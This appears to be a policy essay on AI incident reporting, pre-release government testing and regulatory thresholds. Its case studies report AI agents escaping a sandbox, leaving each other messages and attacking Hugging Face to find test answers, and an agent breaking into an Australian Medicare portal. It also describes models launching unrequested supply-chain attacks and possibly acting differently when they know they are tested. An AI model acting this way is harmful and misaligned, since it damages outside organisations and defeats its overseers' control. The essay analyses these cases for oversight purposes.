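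The EU extends its general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the AI Act. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes three ways to report suspected breaches to the AI Office, two of which require the complainant's name. One route is for companies that build products on another company's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that these companies can complain if they believe the model's provider has broken its obligations. These companies depend on the model and may know it well, but they see only the released version.

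Whistleblowers are most useful when a company has noticed something and decided it does not need reporting, and much less useful when nobody inside has noticed it. The two incidents below include both situations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well the models could hack, and had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents escaped through a vulnerability in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. They then attacked Hugging Face because they inferred it might have the solutions to their test.

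Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion and that the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible. At least one government body therefore knew about the attack by 16 July, but only because the victim had reported it.

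OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff began investigating after an alert on 19 July, and the next day they linked their agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI went public on 21 July, but it is less clear when it told officials. An anonymous source in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said the company had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. A spokesperson confirmed contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but neither gave a date.

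OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages in Artifactory and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory, so they took it offline and made repairs. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

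The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found evidence that agents had used two hijacked Hugging Face accounts to probe the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed that day's event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the company had described. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them publicly.

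Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Institute for Law & AI considers it far from clear whether the breach would have triggered any of the three laws. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches might have applied, since one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. But an internal research model did most of the hacking, and the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers.

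An undisputed duty to report the attack would have changed little, because OpenAI disclosed it publicly a day after making the connection. A law could have given Hugging Face warning only if it covered the escapes in May or the compromise in early July, which happened before the agents had seriously harmed outsiders. The team that noticed the agents in May could in principle have gone to the attorney general. But its members would have needed to work in a protected role and have reasonable cause to believe that the agents posed a catastrophic risk or that OpenAI had broken the law. Reasonable cause would have been hard to argue when the agents appeared to be looking for missing files.

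### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the Australian government learned of it much later. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia), it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

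Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach (83 if both dates are in Australian time).

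The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

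OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted those affected. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Neither the agency that owned the portal nor any other part of the government had noticed it.

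No AI reporting duty seems to have applied. Australia had no mandatory reporting scheme for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, though its government is now considering one. The EU's rules were unlikely to cover an unreleased model that had entered an Australian website. California's SB 53 probably didn't cover it either, given how state officials interpreted the more serious Hugging Face attack. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California's government. The state may share SB 53 incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, whose list doesn't include foreign governments.

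### Which duties would have helped

The table shows when reports would have been due under the two deadlines that US states have chosen, if both incidents and the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack had been reportable.

| What OpenAI's staff knew | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days | What happened without the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents were reaching the internet without permission | 29 May | 10 June | Attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July |
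| 5 July: someone had administrator-level control of Artifactory | 8 July | 20 July | Attack began on 11 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI's agents were probably involved in the attack | 23 July | 4 August | OpenAI went public on 21 July |
| 12 August at the latest: an agent had entered the Medicare portal | 15 August | 27 August | OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September |

In the Hugging Face case, the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. If the law had covered the escape in May, either deadline would have given officials at least a month before the attack. If it had covered only the compromise that responders found on 5 July, a 72-hour deadline would have given officials three days before the attack, and a 15-day deadline would have expired a week after the attack ended. An early report would have helped only if an official had understood it and either warned Hugging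 Face or persuaded OpenAI to keep its evaluations off.

In the Medicare case, a 72-hour reporting deadline would have brought the notice forward by at least 26 days, and a 15-day deadline by at least 14, if the report had gone to Australia. Neither deadline would have shortened the period of up to 54 days before OpenAI's security team documented the breach. Shortening that period would require a duty to look for incidents.

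In August, OpenAI itself called on California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The monitoring would look for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover both 2026 incidents, but it might not cover the escape in May unless "could" extends to agents that have broken out of a sandbox but not yet attacked anyone.

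### What self-reporting cannot fix

Under any of these laws, the developer is the first to judge whether an event must be reported. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at agents using a shared software service as a message board and a route into other systems, and decided the test could continue. They may have decided this in good faith, since strange behaviour is common in hacking tests. Staff are unlikely to report an event to the state if they don't consider it serious enough to stop a test. Heavier penalties would discourage deliberate concealment, but would do much less to prevent honest misjudgement.

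Self-reporting also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age, and said the week before the Sydney hearing that it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. A company that searched less would have fewer incidents to report and might look safer. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised access to the country's government systems and found none. That may well be right, but officials have no independent way to confirm it. They would need to know how many of its records the company had searched, and how, and none of the four items in a Californian incident report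 covers this.

Even accurate reports are of little use unless the agencies receiving them are prepared to read them. California and Illinois direct reports to emergency-management agencies, which usually handle fires, floods and storms. New York is setting up a specialised office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

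Broader reporting duties would create more work for the agencies that receive the reports. A law requiring reports of every sandbox escape would have covered the May warning signs, but it would also have produced many reports about agents that harmed no one. Even with only one email to handle, Services Australia took five days to confirm the vulnerability and nine to tell the prime minister's office. If the portal had held patient records and the agent had still been inside, that nine-day delay could have caused more harm than the 29 days OpenAI took to send the email.

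## Government testing of models before release

Testing a model before release gives a government a chance to find dangers before they cause harm, whereas incident reports reach officials only afterward. CAISI does this testing in the United States, and UK AISI does it in Britain. Since June 2026, the US has also had a separate process led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. Developers hand over their models voluntarily in all three cases.

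### How a test works

Testing requires the developer's agreement, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI can force a developer to supply a model. CAISI reached its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI had renegotiated both by May 2026, when it also reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among the five developers.

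The developer and the testers then agree on which version of the model to test. CAISI says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these versions shows what someone who stole or jailbroke the model could do with it, while testing a version with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could do. Testers need both, because a good filter can make a dangerous model look harmless. The developer may keep training the model afterwards, so results from either version may not hold for the one it releases.

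Some tests are questions with known answers. In others, the model works as an agent in a simulated computer network, and the testers record how far it gets. They usually repeat each task, because a model that fails once may succeed the next time. If a model fails 100 attempts out of 100, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% (at the usual 95% confidence level). At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. After ten failures in ten attempts, the true rate could be as high as 26%. Long, realistic attacks are expensive to repeat, so testers may have the fewest attempts at the tasks that matter most.

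Developers also have a commercial reason to keep testing short. Dean Ball, who contributed to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up.

Other parts of government may see the results or use the model themselves. Officials from several agencies take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through its TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists in AI and national security. The NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Anthropic's Mythos through UK AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The public sees much less, and in June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

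A developer whose model gets a bad result may improve its safeguards or delay the release, but it is not obliged to do anything, and neither testing body can order it to. OpenAI has proposed making CAISI's tests mandatory, but its proposal would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

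### CAISI and UK AISI

Both bodies started in 2023 as AI Safety Institutes, and both governments later took "safety" out of the name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one in June 2025, saying that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure (quoted in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). CAISI is therefore expected to help the industry as well as test its products. It is also the industry's main point of contact in the federal government and tests foreign models. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

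UK AISI, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies security risks from advanced AI, including cyberattacks and models that act against their instructions. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has the legal power to demand a model or block one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no law sets out CAISI's responsibilities, and suggests that more money alone might not give it the authority to do its job.

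CAISI has the smaller budget of the two, according to Transformer. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. But Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said CAISI lacks the staff and compute that large technology companies have for rigorous testing (Gold 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 proposal, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, estimated that an expanded CAISI would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

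CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Ball writes that senior officials fired one within days of hiring him, and that CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared. By November 2026 CAISI had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement could get test results to decision-makers sooner, but it could also make it harder for staff to deliver results the White House doesn't want.

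### What UK AISI found in 2026

UK AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full control. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. When each model could use 10 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens, which takes more computing, improved performance by as much as 59%.

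In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result does not show that Mythos could take over a well-defended company.

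A model's success rate on such a long attack can rise very quickly. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps and can't retry any. If that chance is 90%, it will complete the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step the figure is 19%, and at 98% it is 52%. A government that looked only at completed attacks would see almost none for a long time and then a sudden jump. The average number of steps completed gives an earlier warning.

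UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task's limits. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The environment was simulated, so no real system was at risk.

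The classifiers were off, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often Astra would do this for a customer. It does suggest that a more capable model is not necessarily better at staying within its instructions. UK AISI published the finding on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra. OpenAI and British officials may have known the result earlier, but businesses deciding whether to give Astra access to their systems did not have it when the rollout began.

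### What tests can miss

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use. It might follow rules more carefully, or deliberately do badly at a task where success would alarm the testers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 evidently knew they were being tested, because they were looking for the test's solutions. UK AISI's Astra result is open to the same doubt. If the model had worked out that the network was simulated, it might have been more willing to attack than in a real one, or more careful because it suspected somebody was watching.

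Short access periods make this harder to sort out, because testers need time to build realistic environments, repeat long tasks and look for the prompts or tools that bring out a model's full abilities. UK AISI's experiment with larger token budgets shows that a model can look much weaker than it is if testers stop too soon. Officials therefore learn more from finding a dangerous ability than from failing to find one, particularly after only a few weeks of testing.

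Governments also learn little from release testing about models that developers use only internally. CAISI has tested unreleased models, but only those that developers chose to supply.

Some tests cause harm. During one of OpenAI's, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed three similar breaches and that Meta became the third major developer to report one. UK AISI, a government tester, had a similar problem in July 2026, in a case involving 122 test runs.

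In October, CAISI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down undesired behaviour, notifying the government, and confirming that agents are contained before they resume work. That last check could have made a difference in July, when OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after the company restarted its tests.

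### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, giving the NSA the leading role in testing models. Federal agencies had disagreed for months about who should do the testing, and Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described spy agencies and the Commerce Department as at odds.

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking (testing and scoring) the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others.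 The Commerce Department has a consulting role through its standards institute, NIST. The order does not name CAISI, which is part of NIST.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The 30 days precede the planned release to partners, which may happen before the public release that press reports often describe as the end of the period. The text sets no minimum, so a three-day review would be consistent with it.

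According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft of the order would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. Slaughter and May report that the administration nearly issued the order that month but withdrew it over concerns that it would hold back innovation.

Under one clause, nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer cannot opt out of being designated, but the designation itself imposes no duty. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA decides on designation through "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials took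 longer than 30 days.

Ball argues that the system became compulsory in practice. Within weeks of the order, the government had forced Anthropic's newest models off the market through export controls, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has seen this may not feel free to decline a review, whatever the order says. The pressure comes from the government's other powers, though, and officials would have to decide each time whether to use them.

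The order is also narrower than CAISI's work. The order's threshold is based on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet it. And because access is tied to a planned release, the government's 30 days would never begin for a model that a developer kept for its own use.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | NSA-led process |
|---|---|---|---|
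| What it tests for | National security and public safety risks | Security risks from advanced AI | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| How it gets models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary framework; up to 30 days |
| Power to block a release | None | None | None under the order |
| Results in 2026 | Publication reportedly halted in June | Publishes some results | None published |

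### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It briefed companies on 4 August, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

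A few details of the programme are public. It is supposed to set confidentiality and security rules for the government's access to models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the exclusion of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, emerged on the day the White House told developers about the programme. This is a large omission, because testing before release is arguably most useful for open-weight models. A developer can withdraw or repair a model that it runs on its own servers, but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

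The public does not know which developers take part, how the tests work, what score makes a model covered or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a partner. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to participate, the criteria are too narrow or the reviews are too short. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these gaps exist, because neither the framework nor a list of participants is public.

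### Should the criteria be public?

Governments have good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A cyber benchmark may contain working attacks or unpatched vulnerabilities, and publishing them would help attackers. Publication could also reveal what the NSA knows about hacking. Published questions and answers can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, and the Hugging Face attack showed that agents may look for the answers on their own. A precise public threshold would also let a developer aim just below it or submit a version tuned to score badly.

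These reasons do not cover everything the White House has withheld. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In that statement, the official claimed discretion for the government but did not identify any harm that publication would cause.

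De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that pre-release review is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. She compares this with export controls, for which the US has for decades published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of a computer, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She wants the government to state publicly which capabilities subject a model to review and what standard of evidence applies, so that a developer can predict before a training run ends whether it will face a review.

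The comparison is inexact because a manufacturer can read an encryption key's length from the product's specifications, while a developer can find out how well its model hacks only by testing it, and the result depends on the test. Developers could learn roughly what concerns the government from a public description such as "can attack a defended network without help", but many borderline cases would remain unclear. Releasing practice tasks about as hard as the secret ones would help developers predict a review, but would also help them prepare for the real test.

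Meeting De Mooy's other demands would carry less security risk. She wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. She also calls for published criteria for choosing trusted partners, written reasons and a right of appeal for developers, and annual figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews. A foreign intelligence service would learn little from knowing, for example, that the NSA had reviewed nine models and asked for changes to two.

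The choice of partners also matters commercially. De Mooy counts about 100 organisations with early access, chosen by unpublished criteria, and Nolan reports that critics worry the US government may be deciding who gets a head start. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join a programme without having seen its terms.

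Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and how it is applied, with no outside check on either. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. This would take extra time and money, but it would let independent experts look for errors without making the benchmark public.

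The reported halt to CAISI's publications is harder to defend on security grounds, because CAISI had been able to publish findings before the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials described the halt as a pause while the administration implemented the order. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, shows that the reports prompted questions from Congress that same month. UK AISI continued to publish, and its Astra result gave the public a figure for a serious fault without explaining how to carry out the attack.

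## What can serve as a threshold for intervention

A government has to choose what to measure before it can decide whether to publish its criteria for acting. The candidates so far are the compute used to train a model, the size of the company, the model's capabilities, how much AI research the company's own AI does, past incidents, and expected harm. A measure that works well for deciding which developers a law covers is often a poor guide to when to stop one of them.

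### Coverage and intervention

A coverage threshold should be easy to check and hard to dispute. It can err towards including too many developers, because a harmless company included by mistake only has to file some reports. An intervention threshold has to track the danger much more closely, since a mistake either stops useful work or lets the harm happen. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise policymakers to decide what outcome they want before designing one. They also want governments to be ready to change what a threshold measures, as well as its value.

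Suppose a government ordered developers to stop every training run that reached 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. More than a dozen sites can now complete a run of that size within weeks, so the ban would stop much of the industry's largest work, whether the model was good at hacking or only at translation. Officials would soon have to grant exemptions, and the test they used to decide them would become the real threshold for intervention.

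The opposite mistake is to apply a law only to models with a dangerous capability. The regulator then needs facts about a model before it has the right to demand them, a circular problem that Kwon and Casper found in the rules on internal systems. The NSA's process under Executive Order 14409 has a similar weakness, because the agency depends on developers to offer their models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that a company has a reason not to look for dangers if finding one brings it under the law.

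A government can avoid both mistakes by using two thresholds. Developers that cross the first, cruder threshold must test their models and report the results. Officials then apply a second, more precise threshold to those results to decide when to act.

### Training compute

Training compute can give the earliest warning about a particular model, because the developer plans the total before training starts. The developer also counts the compute used, and outsiders can check that count only roughly from the hardware. Caputo explains that legislators trusted this measure because researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction errors fall steadily as compute and data grow. The size of a training run therefore roughly predicted what the model would be able to do.

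Neither of the two familiar compute thresholds marks a known danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the machine learning literature to suggest that models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP are particularly likely to be catastrophic. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used this figure, and most of the bill's supporters defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. The thresholds in the 2023 executive order were temporary, and the order required the Commerce Secretary to replace them.

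In the EU, the legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission can establish through evaluations or by its own decision. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has them. Caputo expects this compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because only that part of the test gives a small office a definite cutoff.

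OpenAI released its first reasoning models in the same month as the veto, and they exposed the weakness of such cutoffs. The smaller one, o1-mini, was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047's sponsors tried to slow this by adding a second condition, that the training compute had cost at least $100 million.

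Developers can game a compute threshold through their accounting. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether training compute should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, repeat a stretch of training after a crash, or run an experiment that brought no improvement. Suppose a developer spends 9×10^25 FLOP on pre-training and another 2×10^25 on synthetic data and later training. The model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 if everything counts, but not if only pre-training does. Two states with the same threshold could count differently, so only one would cover the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise a harder case, in which a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the company uses that design to train a successor below the threshold.

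Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that training a model with a large amount of compute should be enough to put it under stricter rules, but that using a small amount never proves it belongs under lenient ones. This seems the right way to use compute, and it makes compute a coverage threshold.

### The company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the law to companies. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could use spending on compute instead, or combine spending with a compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois already mix the two approaches by adding a revenue test to their compute threshold for "large" developers.

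A threshold can use a figure from company accounts, which auditors can check. A large developer will have crossed the threshold before it starts training the model that later worries officials. Such a threshold should also need less updating than one based on models, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. Officials without technical training can also understand it.

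Much of the argument rests on dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might protect an important algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also have a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can assess drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous through its maker's later actions.

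A company-based law also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend their existing systems, and under a model-based law, each change raises the question of whether it is big enough to trigger a report. That ambiguity is how Kwon and Casper's imaginary company went from January to March without reporting anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report regularly on any major new capability it has found, and also whenever it makes a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

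A developer could divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in other industries, for instance by treating banks under common control as one bank. They also expect any attempt to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. Their argument is convincing for American companies with audited accounts, but less so for a developer abroad or one that a foreign state finances.

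They take under-inclusion more seriously. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a small company could pose a large risk, and they admit they have no very good answer. The $1 billion threshold would also miss someone who had stolen a model's weights. A revenue threshold could miss a developer that keeps its best models for internal use, since it may sell very little. A spending threshold becomes less reliable as capabilities get cheaper. If the cost of matching today's best models fell by a factor of three each year, which is at the slow end of the estimates for compute, what costs $1 billion now would cost about $37 million in three years.

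Company size is useless as an intervention threshold, because a large developer is always above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that it would work as one. They leave open what the covered companies would have to do, which could range from disclosure to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants. They also allow that a separate trigger for models with clearly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable, if legislators drafted it cautiously.

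### What the model can do

Capability thresholds are a much more direct measure of danger, and developers have written the most detailed ones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before the company releases a model that reaches the "High" capability level. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

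For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

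A capability threshold can't be crossed before the capability exists, so it gives less warning than a compute threshold. It can still be crossed well before any harm occurs, if somebody runs the right tests during training. But tests can become less useful over time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Even if Astra had seen none of the answers, the old test could no longer show whether the next model was better.

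Tests of how a model behaves are less settled than tests of its skill. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In UK AISI's simulation, however, Astra launched unrequested attacks far more often than Sol. The scenarios differed, so both results may be correct. But a government with a threshold for misbehaviour would have reached opposite conclusions about which model was safer, depending on which test it used.

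Developers can also change their own thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. Anthropic published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. The latest, according to Anthropic (2026), revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat. Such revisions may well be improvements, but a government that adopted a company's threshold would be letting the company change it.

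The response to a model crossing a threshold matters as much as the threshold itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objected that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do when a model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, with Astra possibly at that level. OpenAI therefore worked out much of its response after it had the model.

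### The pace of automated AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, responded with a report that proposes a conditional plan for pacing. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research and development (R&D) are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute out of that research and into safety work, protecting society against misuse, or spreading existing AI more widely.

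The institute wants CAISI to draft the thresholds as part of a set of guidelines. It does not claim that automation justifies intervention yet. It suggests that concrete thresholds could help the two sides in the debate compromise, since some of their disagreement is about how much research AI will ever automate. Someone who doubts that AI research will speed up dramatically loses little by accepting a threshold they think nobody will reach. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are still not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the downsides.

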